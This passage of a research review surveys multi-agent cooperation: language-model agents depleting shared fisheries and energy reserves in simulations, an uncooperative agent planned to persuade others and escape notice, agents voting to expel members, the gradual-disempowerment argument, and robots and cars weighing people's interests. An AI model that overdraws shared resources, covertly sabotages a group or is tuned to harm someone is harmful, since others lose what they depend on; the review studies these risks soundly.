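| Distributed coordination | Messages between neighbours at every step | None during operation, but someone supplies the graph and the feedback | Works only for small groups |
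| Shared budget | Each agent presents its tokens | An operator that counts and enforces | Fails if the cap is too high |
| Price | Agents receive the current price | An operator that estimates harm and collects payment | Favours those who can pay |
| Social law | Little or none | A designer beforehand, and someone to enforce the law | Can become outdated |

A social law with a shared budget seems the simplest choice for a company that runs all the agents in a building, and RECON could help find harms that the law missed. Agents from competing companies have no common designer, so they would need an operator or regulator with the power to refuse access.

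### Language models sharing a resource

Language-model agents might avoid some of this harm without such rules, if they can foresee the results of their joint behaviour. Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Cooperate or Collapse* with a simulation called GovSim. In one scenario, five agents running the same model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. The fish they leave double each month up to that limit, so the agents can take 50 tons a month, or 10 each, without reducing the stock. They choose their catches privately, then see what everyone took and discuss it.

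GPT-4o, the best of the fifteen models tested, sustained the resource for all twelve months in 53.3 per cent of runs. Many smaller models exhausted it in the first month. Discussion reduced overuse by 21 per cent. When a newcomer who cared only about its own profit joined four established agents, GPT-4o's survival rate fell to 33.3 per cent. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same danger for agents that share a daily pool of software credits, where agents that limit their use lose out to the others.

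Agents did significantly better when Piatti and colleagues prompted them to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) gives the prompt's wording, which includes how much everyone can take before the stock falls. The agents therefore don't have to work out that limit, which is the hardest part of the problem. In a real system, somebody would have to know the limit and keep it up to date.

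Newer models still overuse shared resources in some conditions. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had four copies of the same model (GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3) share an energy reserve for 24 rounds. Each agent's goal was to maintain its own electricity supply, and the agents couldn't communicate. The researchers warned them in the prompt that heavy use could reduce what the group had later, but didn't ask them to preserve the reserve.

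Together, the agents needed 11 kWh a round from the reserve. All three models preserved the reserve when it could renew at least that much each round, but overdrew it when it could renew at most 9.17 kWh. In the second case, the reserve had fallen below the level at which it renews fastest by rounds 5 to 7. Requests over the first twelve rounds averaged 1.21 times the maximum renewal, and the agents' full need was 1.2 times the maximum, so on average they hardly cut back. If each agent had requested about 0.46 kWh less, under 5 per cent of its nightly demand, the initial gap would have closed.

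Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also calculated what ideal planners would do. A planner acting for the whole group could sustain the reserve, and so could four selfish planners who discounted each later round by a factor of 0.95. With a factor of 0.90, the selfish planners depleted it about as badly as the models did. Short-sightedness is therefore a plausible explanation for the models' behavior, but the models were never given a discount factor, and poor arithmetic could produce the same result. The experiment also used mostly small, inexpensive models, which may plan worse than the strongest ones.

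### What changes as groups grow

Willis and colleagues studied larger groups by having Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini write strategies as computer programs. Half of the instructions asked for selfish strategies and half for strategies that benefit the group. In the threshold game, every player receives 2 if at least half contribute, and a player who doesn't contribute keeps an extra 1.

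The value of contributing depends on how likely one more contribution is to change the outcome. If each of the others contributes half the time, that chance is 37.5 per cent in a group of 4 and about 10 per cent in a group of 64. In the larger group, contributing is worth about 0.2 to the player and 12.7 to everyone together, but the player gives up 1 to contribute. An agent that considers only its own user won't contribute, even though the group would gain far more than the player gives up.

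The team then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and instructions of more successful users. The table shows the groups' final totals on a scale from 0 per cent (the worst possible) to 100 per cent (the best).

| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Paying into a fund that everyone shares | 65% | 4% |
| Avoiding a disaster by reaching a threshold | 57% | 23% |
| Harvesting a resource that grows back | 91% | 15% |

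With 64 players, selfish instructions dominated in all three games. Group size had such a large effect that a trial with four agents could make a much larger deployment look safer than it is. But the agents had only two possible actions and couldn't communicate, and the simulated users cared only about their agents' earnings. Willis and colleagues present the results as signs of risk rather than predictions.

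### Agents that make their own rules

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), five agents in a GovSim fishery wrote laws as short programs and voted on them, and the software enforced the laws. Each agent needed 7 units of fish a round. The test covered eight models.

When there were enough fish, the share of runs in which the community lasted twelve rounds without anyone starving was 52.5 per cent without lawmaking and 75 per cent with it, but the difference wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. When the lake could eventually supply only 28 units a round, enough for four agents, the share was 0 per cent without lawmaking and 2.5 per cent with it.

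Having the agents reason at greater length raised the share of successful communities to 27.5 per cent, as did starting them with a treasury of 100 units. All eleven communities that succeeded with longer reasoning had removed at least one member, while ten of the eleven that succeeded with the treasury kept all five. The treasury could cover a shortfall of 7 units in every round, but most communities still failed to use it in time. Letting one agent pass laws without a vote raised the share only to 15 per cent, an increase that could have been due to chance.

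Rehm's measure counts a community as surviving even if it expelled someone, as long as nobody starved. A designer who cares about side effects on others would have to count the expelled agent's loss. Support for removals also depended heavily on the form of the vote. Agents approved the same removal law 8 per cent of the time when a preview named the victim and 55 per cent when the removal would happen later. Adding a single sentence to the prompt could raise support for an agent's own removal from 2.5 to 91 per cent. Because votes are this sensitive to wording, designers should fix basic protections in advance rather than rely on agents to protect a minority among themselves.

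### Harm that accumulates across society

The same arithmetic could apply to whole economies. If 1,000 firms each use AI to replace 0.05 per cent of a country's jobs, together they replace half the jobs, though no single firm's decision looks important. A bystander check on each assistant would miss this if it treated the other 999 firms' decisions as fixed.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways in which groups of AI systems can fail. Agents with compatible goals may fail to coordinate, agents with different goals may come into conflict, and agents that should compete may collude. The paper also describes conditions that make failure more likely, such as competition that rewards aggressive agents, as with the simulated users who copied selfish instructions. It collects examples of these risks but doesn't measure how common the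 failures are in real deployments.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose influence over society even if no AI system seizes power or disobeys its user. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. This dependence, along with laws and votes, helps people resist decisions that harm them. If AI can do the work more cheaply, each organisation has a reason to use it, and those that refuse may lose to competitors. People's bargaining power then falls, and organisations that no longer need them can use their wealth to change the laws, which weakens people further.

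The first steps of this argument are ordinary economics, but the conclusion requires more than that. People who lose their jobs can still vote, and some will own shares in the companies that replaced them. Governments could tax those companies and distribute the money. Kulveit and colleagues worry that these protections may weaken as governments come to depend less on their citizens. It is unclear how quickly this would happen, or whether people would notice in time to stop it.

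AI assistants that serve their users well could also warn them about the trend and help them organise against it, which is a good reason to doubt that the outcome is inevitable. But good advice doesn't remove the conflict between individual and shared interests. An assistant could correctly tell a shop owner that everyone would be better off if no shop automated, and that she will go out of business if hers is the only shop that doesn't.

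The fishery and energy experiments show that groups of agents can exhaust a resource they all need. They don't test whether people lose control of their institutions, which remains a prediction. Researchers could look for early signs by tracking how much of a government's revenue depends on people's work, and how often officials overrule an AI system's recommendation. They would also need to compare places that adopted AI widely with similar places that didn't, because comparing individual firms would miss any loss they all cause together.

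## Keeping a considerate agent from being exploited

An agent that accommodates other people can be exploited, much as a shop owner who holds back from automating can lose customers to a rival who doesn't. Someone who knows how the agent treats others can stand in its way, misstate what they need, or invent extra people for it to consider. This harms the agent's user and people who deal with the agent honestly.

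### Standing in the way

*Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) analyses meetings between pedestrians and self-driving cars as a game of *chicken*. In the classic version, two drivers speed towards each other and whoever swerves loses. Suppose a woman wants to cross in front of a self-driving car. Either side loses 1 point by waiting, and each loses 100 in a collision. Each pair of numbers gives her score, then the car's.

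| | Car keeps going | Car yields |
|---|---|---|
| She crosses | −100, −100 | **0, −1** |
| She waits | −1, 0 | −1, −1 |

If a pedestrian is certain the car will yield, crossing gets her 0 and waiting gets her −1, so she always crosses. With a human driver she can't be certain. If the driver fails to stop with probability p, crossing is worth −100p on average, so she waits whenever p is above 1 per cent. Careful drivers get through faster because some other drivers are drunk or distracted.

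Once the pedestrian has stepped out, even a purely selfish car yields, because it loses 1 by yielding and more by hitting her. A considerate agent can also be exploited when it would lose nothing from contact. Suppose a delivery robot loses 1 by waiting for someone in a corridor, and she would lose 5 if it brushed past her. A selfish robot brushes past, but a robot with a caring coefficient above 0.2 waits for as long as she stands there.

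In a 2016 summary of the work, *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, Millard-Ball imagines city centres where pedestrians cross at will and cyclists ride in the middle of the lane. Autonomous cars could also cut in front of each other, since the other car will brake. Cities could respond with fences and fines for jaywalking, or accept slower cars and design streets for walking. Calling this exploitation assumes the car should have had priority. If a pedestrian saves a few seconds and a passenger loses a few, the total delay is unchanged, and many people would welcome streets where cars give way. That reasoning doesn't hold if twenty people in a row delay a passenger on her way to hospital.

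Field evidence is still limited. *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust* (Camara and Fox, 2022) cites a 2017 questionnaire and a 2019 video analysis as evidence that pedestrians may take advantage of vehicles once they understand that the vehicles always yield. The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell* reports Millard-Ball's caveat that people may keep waiting as long as they can't tell autonomous cars from human-driven ones. Trials in mixed traffic could therefore underestimate the problem.

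Laboratory games give better evidence that people are more willing to exploit machines. In *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation* (2024), participants cooperated with human partners 52 per cent of the time and with AI partners 49 per cent of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. But in 40.6 per cent of refusals to cooperate with AI, the participant had expected the partner to cooperate, compared with 29.5 per cent of refusals with humans. Participants therefore took advantage of a partner they expected to cooperate in about 21 per cent of all decisions with AI and 14 per cent with humans.

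*Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026), a research review, adds that people report less guilt about exploiting machines. It also describes a 2019 study in which a cooperative bot was less able to get people to cooperate when they knew it was a bot. An owner could protect an agent by hiding that it is a machine, but this would deceive everyone it meets. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* finds that people in some cultures don't show this tendency to exploit algorithms, so a designer can't assume that a test in one country will predict behaviour in another.

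### Threatening not to yield

Camara and Fox model a pedestrian and a vehicle that approach the same point, each moving one or two squares per turn. Under the best strategies, the vehicle sometimes doesn't slow down, and a small share of encounters end in a collision. That risk gives pedestrians a reason to let the vehicle pass. Camara and Fox reject deliberate crashes as unethical and look for milder penalties, such as sounding a horn or moving uncomfortably close.

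A milder penalty has to be more frequent. If a blast of the horn is worth −4 to the woman, it must follow more than a quarter of her crossings to make waiting the better choice. The penalty would also punish people who never meant to block the car, such as someone who walks slowly or is confused. The threat can't change their behaviour, because they can't move any faster.

The right penalty size is also hard to measure. When Camara and Fox had pairs of people walk towards each other in a laboratory, participants behaved as if a collision were no worse than losing about 3 seconds. Participants facing a virtual car in a headset accepted almost any delay to avoid a collision. A designer who relied on the first experiment would build a much more aggressive car than necessary.

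### Misstating needs

An agent that weighs several people's interests usually learns them from the people themselves. Suppose a robot has four hours to divide between Ana and Ben, and each hour raises a person's value by 1. Ana starts at 6 and Ben at 4. Under the worst-off rule, the robot gives Ben three hours and Ana one, so both reach 7. If Ana claims to be at 2, she gets three hours and Ben gets one. The robot believes that both are at 5, but Ana is really at 9.

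If a robot maximizes the sum of people's gains, a person can get more of its help by exaggerating how much that help is worth. If the robot has four hours to give, and an hour is worth 2 to Ana and 3 to Ben, it gives Ben all four hours, for a total gain of 12. If Ana claims that an hour is worth 30 to her, she gets all four and the real gain falls to 8. Ben can reply by claiming 300, and soon the robot can't learn from their claims how much either of them values its help.

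A rule is *strategy-proof* if nobody can gain by misrepresenting their preferences, whatever the others do. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) study a robot that watches several people act, infers what each wants, and then tries to maximise their total reward. They apply Allan Gibbard's theorems to the case where people care much more about what the robot does later than about what they do while it watches. In that case, a strategy-proof rule that doesn't use chance must either limit the robot to two possible outcomes or let one person decide alone. Strategy-proof rules that do use chance can only mix rules of roughly these kinds.

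If a robot uses a majority vote to choose between two places to store some tools, nobody gains by voting dishonestly, because voting for the place you like less can only help it win. With three places, a voter can gain by lying. Suppose Ana values the places at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and one of her two colleagues votes for the second place and the other for the third. If Ana votes honestly, the three places tie and the robot picks one at random, which gives her an average value of 0.33. If she votes for her second choice, it wins and she gets 0.4.

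Ana has less reason to lie if her vote affects her directly. Suppose each person votes by working with the tools in their chosen place for a day, and the robot then keeps the tools in the winning place for a day. Ana would now lose 0.1 by pretending to prefer the second place and gain only 0.07, so she votes honestly. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games: Definition and Collegial Mechanisms*, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) calculate that in votes of this size, the share of possible preferences that can make lying worthwhile falls from a third to a ninth. Lying is never worthwhile if the direct consequences of voting matter enough compared with the robot's later actions.

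This method also has drawbacks for honest people. A colleague in a wheelchair can't spend a day working from a high shelf to show that she would like a robot to fetch things from it. Watching people's choices reveals their favourites but not how strongly they prefer them, and Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues prove that knowing everyone's favourite isn't always enough to maximise the group's total welfare. Other mechanisms charge people for the losses that their reports cause others, which can make honest reporting the best strategy but puts people with little money at a disadvantage.

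### Copies and invented people

Suppose ten people share 100 hours of a robot's time equally, so each gets 10. If one of them, Ben, registers four extra accounts, the robot divides the time among fourteen accounts. Ben gets 35.7 hours and each of the others gets 7.1.

Fickinger, Critch and colleagues discuss a real system with this weakness: Tay, a chatbot Microsoft released in 2016 that learned from conversations on Twitter. Within 24 hours, a group of pranksters had taught it to make racist comments, partly because their messages were extreme and partly because there were so many pranksters. Giving each demonstration real consequences would discourage the extreme messages, but Fickinger and colleagues don't try to solve the problem of numbers.

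How much someone can gain from false identities depends on the rule for combining interests. Under a sum, a person who poses as five people counts five times. Under the worst-off rule, identical copies change nothing, but inventing one person in a desperate situation can divert all of the agent's help. The formula that Heitzig and Potham use to combine people's power can be exploited in both ways, because it adds a term for each person and the term is largest for those with the least power. With ξ at 1, raising someone from 1 bit to 2 reduces the sum by ¼. If she poses as three people, the same help seems to reduce it by ¾.

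Someone can exploit a considerate agent by inventing extra claimants so that their own goals get more weight. This problem is worse when the claimants are AI agents, because programs are easy to copy. An agent that gives weight to other agents' goals should therefore count the people those agents serve rather than the agents themselves.

### Selfish agents among cooperative ones

In *The Subtle Art of Defection*, Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues (2025) measured how much one uncooperative agent can harm a group. They ran four language-model agents, one of them uncooperative, for up to twelve rounds in GovSim, the resource-sharing simulation from Piatti and colleagues. A separate program planned the uncooperative agent's behaviour in advance, choosing plans that would bring high returns, persuade the others and escape notice, and revised the plan after every round.

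| Model | Rounds survived, all cooperative | Rounds survived, one uncooperative | Full survival, all cooperative | Full survival, one uncooperative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 12.0 | 6.0 | 100% | 20% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12.0 | 5.2 | 100% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 10.0 | 3.5 | 80% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.0 | 2.0 | 20% | 0% |
| Mistral Large | 6.7 | 4.6 | 33% | 20% |
| Mistral 7B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0% | 0% |

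The results for the two GPT models are the clearest evidence, because their groups never failed without the uncooperative agent. The Mistral 7B groups exhausted the resource in the first round with or without that agent, so their results provide no evidence about exploitation. Because of the planning, this is also a test of deliberate sabotage more than of ordinary selfishness. The newcomer in the original GovSim tests, which sought only its own profit, did less damage to GPT-4o's groups.

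The uncooperative agent probably didn't profit. With GPT-5-mini, the average amount each agent collected fell from 120 to 55, which is a total of about 220 for the group. The paper's inequality score of 0.2 implies that no agent took more than about 45 per cent of that total on average. That is roughly 99 units, less than the 120 it would have earned by cooperating. A considerate group therefore needs protection even from agents that gain nothing by exploiting it.

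Language models may be easy to exploit. *CoopEval* (2026), which tests ways of sustaining cooperation between them, cites evidence that earlier models were more forgiving and slower to retaliate than people. An agent with a fixed weight on its partner's welfare is also easy to exploit, according to the work on empathy in active inference agents.

### What the defences cost honest people

The simplest defence is to limit everyone's values to a scale from 0 to 1, so that Ana's claim of 30 counts as 1. She can still report 1 for what she wants and 0 for everything else, which gives her more influence than a colleague who honestly reports 0.5 and 0.4. Like normalising, the limit hides how much more some people stand to lose than others. Heitzig and Potham's scale depends less on what people report, because the agent estimates each person's chances of attaining her goals, though people could still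 hide what they are able to do.

A cap on the agent's total sacrifice protects its user, because the caring coefficient limits only what the agent gives up for each benefit. If returning a key takes three steps and thirty people ask for it in a day, each request may fall within that limit, but the agent loses 90 steps in total. With a daily cap of 30 steps, it would help the first ten people and refuse the rest, however urgent their needs. A separate cap for each person stops early arrivals from using up all 30 steps, but it runs out soonest for whoever needs the most help, such as a wheelchair user who has to ask for every door. Neither cap can apply where refusing would injure someone, so a self-driving car must stop for pedestrians even after reaching its cap.

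The agent could instead give less weight to people who have behaved badly. Suppose it halves a person's weight each time it thinks she has made a false claim. In the earlier storeroom example, the robot returns the key only if its weight on the next person is above 0.1. Four suspected false claims reduce a weight of 1 to about 0.06, so the robot keeps the key, even though it would lose 3 by returning it and she would lose 30 without it.

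The agent will sometimes give black marks to honest people. If it wrongly marks 10 per cent of their interactions, about 13 per cent of those people will have at least four marks after twenty interactions. If illness makes a woman miss appointments and change her requests, so that the agent marks 30 per cent of her interactions, her chance of reaching four marks is 89 per cent. A minimum weight above 0.1 would keep the key available to her, and letting old marks expire would help her recover smaller favours.

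Under *conditional cooperation*, an agent decides whether to help someone based on that person's last action. In the strict version, tit for tat, the agent helps if she helped last time and otherwise refuses. This works badly when people make mistakes, because one slip can start a long series of refusals. *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025) ran matches of 1,000 rounds between strategies written by language models. In some matches, each player's move had a 10 per cent chance of being flipped. The table shows the effect of that error rate when the helper loses 1 point and the other side gains 3.

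| How often the agent forgives a refusal | Agent helps someone who follows the same rule | Agent helps someone who tries never to help | Her average gain if she follows the rule | Her average gain if she tries never to help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 50% | 18% | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| One time in three | 79% | 42% | 1.57 | 1.16 |
| One time in two | 83% | 54% | 1.67 | 1.52 |
| Always | 90% | 90% | 1.80 | **2.60** |

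An agent that always forgives rewards people for never helping. Forgiving half of all refusals is enough to keep most cooperation going, while still making it slightly better to help than to refuse. But the agent can't distinguish a person who refuses to help from one who is unable to, perhaps because she is ill or has nothing to offer. As a result, a person who is unable to help receives help 54 per cent of the time instead of 90. The agent could exempt people who can't return favours, but it would need evidence of their circumstances, and many would rather lose the help than tell an office robot about an illness.

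Conditional strategies like tit for tat are also harder to apply in a group, as Willis and colleagues note. In their game, the group doubles whatever its members contribute and shares the result equally. If all four members contribute 1, each ends up with 2. If one keeps her 1, she ends up with 2.5 and the others with 1.5. The players see only how many contributed, so they can't withhold help from the free rider alone. If they all stop contributing, everyone ends up with 1. The agent would do better to keep contributing while most others do, and accept a small loss to the few who don't.

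Requiring verified identity is the most direct defence against extra accounts, but it can harm a person without documents more than the attack would. When Ben registered four extra accounts, each of the other nine people lost 2.9 hours. If the robot serves only people with verified documents, an honest person who has none loses all 10 of her hours. Cleaners, visitors and temporary staff are the most likely to lack documents. A colleague could vouch for them, or the agent could give unverified accounts a small allowance, though the allowance would give Ben some reason to create more accounts.

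These defences make most sense for favours. An agent could protect everyone from serious harm, whatever their record, and apply caps and conditions only to small favours such as fetching parcels or giving up a meeting room. People would then have a reason to describe favours as emergencies, so someone other than the agent should be able to review disputed cases.

To test the agent's defences, a designer can simulate a person who knows all the agent's rules and tries to get as much from it as possible. The difference between what this person gets and what an honest person gets shows how much someone gains by exploiting the agent. The designer should then simulate honest people who are slow, ill or unable to return favours, and compare what they receive with and without the defences. If a defence reduces what they receive by more than it reduces the exploiter's gains, the agent is better off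 tolerating some exploitation.

### When the weight is negative

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues warn that the same method can make an agent harm people on purpose. This only requires making the caring coefficient negative. In the storeroom example, the next person's value is −40 if the robot keeps the key. Suppose the robot could also spend 5 steps making the storeroom unusable, which would lower her value by another 60, to −100. With a coefficient of 0, the robot would keep the key but have no reason to take those steps. It would take them if the coefficient were below about −0.08, because the drop in her value would then outweigh the extra steps.

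Better information makes a hostile agent more dangerous. A considerate robot could use someone's value functions to protect what matters most to them, but a hostile robot could use the same functions to target it. A developer could have the software reject negative weights, but an owner with enough access could get the same result by reversing the sign of the value functions. Testing the agent's behaviour is more reliable. An indifferent agent may harm people when this saves it effort, but it doesn't give up reward to leave someone worse off. If an agent repeatedly gives up reward to harm someone, and nobody else benefits, its owner has probably given that person a negative weight.

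A defence against exploitation can accidentally make an agent try to harm people. If the agent lowers the weight it gives a person's interests by a fixed amount after each supposed offence, with no minimum, the weight eventually falls below zero. The agent then goes out of its way to harm her, even if she is honest and the supposed offences were appointments she missed through illness.

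## Planning robot movement around people

Most of the agents described so far have worked only in simulated grids, games and offices. Mobile robots and self-driving cars move among real people, who may step aside, get startled or refuse to move. Engineers have had to build consideration for others into planners that choose a new movement several times a second.

### Adding people to the cost of a path

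A basic planner divides the floor into small squares and searches for the shortest route that doesn't hit anything. In *A Human Aware Mobile Robot Motion Planner* (2007), Sisbot and colleagues added penalties for disturbing people. One rises as the robot gets closer to a person, another applies where the person would have to turn to see the robot, and a third applies where furniture or a wall hides the robot, because it could startle the person when it comes out nearby.

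Suppose a robot has to cross a lounge where a woman is reading in an armchair. It can come out from behind a bookcase and pass close behind her chair, or take a longer route in front of her.

| Cost | Behind the chair | In front of her |
|---|---|---|
| Length, at 1 per metre | 6 | 9 |
| Closeness | 4 | 1 |
| Outside her view | 3 | 0 |
| Surprise | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 15 | **10** |

The robot takes the longer route in front of her, although a planner that counted only length would go behind her. The designer can multiply the last three terms by a weight, which works much like a caring coefficient. The robot goes in front of her when the weight is above 3/8, because the weighted reduction in disturbance is then larger than the added distance.

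This method needs no information about the woman's goals, but it assumes she stays where she is. If she gets up, a route that was polite a moment ago may lead the robot straight into her. A newer planner, in a dissertation by Karwowski, uses penalties that depend on time as well as place. It generates candidate paths partly from a model of how pedestrians walk and partly by sampling speeds the robot could adopt.

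### Why a cautious robot freezes

Costs and predictions of this kind work well with a few people, but in a crowd they can prevent a robot from finding a path. Trautman and Krause (2010) call this the *freezing robot problem* in *Unfreezing the Robot*. Once the surroundings are complicated enough, the planner classifies every way forward as unsafe, so the robot stops or makes unnecessary manoeuvres. Yet a workable path usually exists, as Trautman (2013) points out in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*.

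Suppose ten people are walking towards a robot, and each has a 20 per cent chance of crossing its path if they ignore it. If these chances are independent, the probability that at least one person crosses is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent. A planner that accepts at most a 5 per cent risk of conflict will therefore stop.

Trautman and Krause argue that a robot's failure to find a way through a crowd has little to do with how it predicts each person's path or how uncertain those predictions are. If ten people are walking shoulder to shoulder, a robot that knows exactly where each would go in its absence still finds no gap. The mistake is to leave out the robot's effect on them, since people in crowds make room for each other.

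Their remedy is to predict everyone's movements together, including the robot's. The model starts with the paths each person is likely to take, then gives a very low probability to any combination in which two of them would collide. The robot can then plan to go through a gap that will open as it approaches. Suppose that, in the example, 98 per cent of the people who would have crossed the robot's path step aside. Each person's chance of getting in the way falls to 0.4 per cent and the total risk to about 4 per cent, so the robot can go.

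Tests in real crowds provide good evidence for this approach. Trautman, Ma and colleagues (2013) completed 488 robot runs for *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*. At densities near one person per square metre, the cooperative planner did about as well as people steering the robot by remote control. A planner that didn't model cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the cooperative one.

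People may cooperate less than the model assumes. If only 80 per cent of those in the way step aside, the robot still calculates a risk of 4 per cent, but the true risk is about 34 per cent. A person looking at a phone may not notice the robot, and someone with a walking frame may be unable to move in time. The robot therefore needs a separate rule that makes it brake for anyone who hasn't moved, whatever it predicted. A designer can test this by increasing the share of simulated people who never adjust and recording how close the robot comes to them.

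Stopping isn't always safe either, particularly on a road. *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles* (Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues, 2019) cites an analysis of Californian crashes involving self-driving cars, in which 57 per cent were human drivers running into the back of the self-driving car, often because it did something they didn't expect. Rear-end collisions are common between human drivers too, so the figure alone doesn't show how much the cars' caution contributed.

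### Penalising inconvenience to another driver

A planner that counts on people to react can also use this against them. If the car knows that a driver will brake to avoid a crash, the fastest plan may be to cut in front of her. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, report that as planners got better at predicting reactions, cars began to cut people off and inch forward at junctions to go first. They propose adding a penalty for inconvenience:

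total cost = car's own cost + λ × max(0, other driver's cost − her cost in the alternative)

Here λ sets how courteous the car is. The formula resembles the loss-only reward because the car gets no credit for making the driver better off than in the alternative. Sun and colleagues defend this with evidence that people mind losses more than they value equal gains. They also point out that penalizing the driver's whole cost would penalize the car for delays it didn't cause.

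They compare three alternatives, in which the car isn't there, does everything it can to help her, or keeps doing what it was already doing. Suppose a driver wants to turn right onto a road where a self-driving car is approaching from her left. Turning at once would delay her by 2 seconds, and waiting for the car would delay her by 6. If the car lets her go first, it loses 3 seconds. With λ at 1, the alternatives have these effects:

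| Alternative | Her delay in the alternative | Penalty if the car goes first | What the car does |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car isn't there | 2 | 4 | Yields |
| The car helps as much as it can | 2 | 4 | Yields |
| The car keeps its speed | 6 | 0 | Goes first |

Sun and colleagues found the same pattern when they simulated this junction. Comparing the car's actions with keeping the same speed treats its existing behaviour as given, so a car that has already sped up towards the junction receives no further penalty for holding the driver up. The stepwise inaction baseline has the same weakness. Keeping the same speed may still seem the fairest comparison, since the car's passenger also has somewhere to be.

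The other two alternatives, an empty space and a car that helps as much as it can, lead to different behavior when someone else is in the human driver's way. In another simulation, an obstacle blocks the self-driving car's lane, so it has to use the oncoming lane, where a human driver is approaching. A selfish car pulls out and makes her brake, while a courteous one waits. When a third car behind it is also about to pull out, a very courteous car backs up to block that car until the human driver has passed. It does this because it is compared with a car that helps as much as it can, so failing to hold back the third car counts as inconveniencing her. It would have no reason to block the third car if it were compared with an empty space.

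The planner gave no weight to the blocked car, much as the agent that fenced off Alice's garden gave too little weight to Bob. Sun and colleagues say that this manoeuvre may not be practical on real roads, and that more work is needed on being courteous to many people at once.

In ordinary lane changes, increasing λ made the car leave a larger gap, so the driver behind braked less. When she was going slightly faster, the courteous car merged behind her. These simulations used a tenth-scale road, and the car planned only one second ahead. The car was given the driver's exact cost function, and its planner assumed she would respond in the way that minimized it.

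To test whether human drivers are courteous in this sense, the team used recordings of 153 lane changes on a Californian motorway. They fitted a model of drivers' preferences to 100 of them, first without the courtesy term and then with it. Because adding a term nearly always improves the fit to the training examples, they compared the two versions on the other 53. The version with courtesy produced paths much closer to what the drivers had done and left more room for the driver behind.

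This suggests that drivers consider how much they inconvenience others, but self-interest may explain some of it, since a driver who merges too closely risks being hit from behind. Both versions penalized being near other cars, which should account for part of that motive.

### Estimating how selfish another driver is

A car also has to judge how much consideration it can expect from others. Schwarting and colleagues use *social value orientation*, a measure from psychology of how someone divides rewards between themselves and another person. They express it as an angle, φ:

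utility = cos φ × own reward + sin φ × other's reward

An egoistic driver has an angle of 0° and considers only their own reward. A prosocial driver, at 45°, gives both rewards equal weight, and an altruistic driver, at 90°, considers only the other person's. A competitive driver, at −45°, gains from the other's loss. For angles φ between −90° and 90°, tan φ is the caring coefficient when the driver's own reward has a weight of 1. If braking lowers a driver's reward by 1 and raises the other driver's by 3, the driver brakes when tan φ is above 1/3, or φ is above about 18°.

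The self-driving car estimates each driver's angle by predicting how the driver would move at several possible angles and comparing these paths with what the driver actually does. It updates the estimate as it watches. It then plans its own movement along with everyone else's, so that each movement is the best response to the others. Collision limits apply whatever the angles are.

Schwarting and colleagues tested the predictions on 92 recorded merges on US Highway 101.

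| Assumption about the other drivers | Squared error, compared with the baseline |
|---|---|
| They keep to their lane and don't react (baseline) | 1.00 |
| They react, but are egoistic | 0.95 |
| They react, with the best fixed angle for each merge | 0.82 |
| They react, with an angle that the program keeps updating | **0.75** |

Allowing the angle to vary improved predictions more than treating driving as a game between selfish drivers did. But squaring the error exaggerates the improvement, since a 25 per cent drop in squared error corresponds to a drop of about 13 per cent in the typical distance between the predicted and actual positions.

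The angle may also be a weaker measure of a driver's character than its origin in psychology suggests. In one recorded merge, the driver in the target lane seemed egoistic at first, then became more prosocial and dropped back, then seemed egoistic again once the other car was in, all within seconds. Merging drivers were also more competitive than drivers already in the lane, perhaps because their lane was ending. A car that classified drivers as selfish after one merge would often be wrong about how they behave at the next junction.

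In a simulated left turn across traffic, the self-driving car waited for two egoistic drivers and then turned in front of an altruistic one who had slowed down. This saves time, but a car that learns to recognise considerate drivers can make them do all the waiting. Pedestrians who take advantage of a vehicle that yields create the reverse problem. A designer could record how much the car delays drivers at each estimated angle, and give the car a prosocial angle if it delays altruistic drivers most. The recorded merges tested only the predictions, so they don't show how real drivers would respond to such a car.

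### Measuring how much freedom of movement people keep

Besides its effects on delay and distance, a robot can reduce people's empowerment, or how much their movements influence what happens next. *In Search of a Lost Metric* (Baddam, Chalaki and colleagues, 2025) uses empowerment to evaluate finished robots, not to train them.

The program describes a person's situation with a grid centred on her that records which squares around her are occupied and how fast the occupants are moving. One neural network estimates how likely she is to make each move, another predicts how the grid will change, and a third tries to work out her move from the new grid:

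empowerment ≈ log₂(chance of her move, given the new grid / chance of her move beforehand)

If she is equally likely to make any of four moves, each has a 25 per cent chance beforehand. If the new grid reveals her move with 90 per cent confidence in open space, her estimated empowerment is log₂(0.9/0.25), or about 1.8 bits. In a dense crowd, where the new grid looks much the same whatever she does, the confidence might be 40 per cent and her estimated empowerment about 0.7 bits.

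Baddam and colleagues tested the measure in a simulation where a robot and several people start on a circle and cross to the opposite side. They ran 500 trials with each of four robots. One moved in a straight line at constant speed, one used ORCA (a standard rule for avoiding collisions), and two were trained with the reinforcement learning methods SAC and SARL.

As a sensible measure should, people's empowerment fell as they met in the middle, recovered afterwards, and was lower in larger crowds. But a standard discomfort score stayed at zero until someone came too close and then jumped, so it didn't reflect that people were gradually running out of room.

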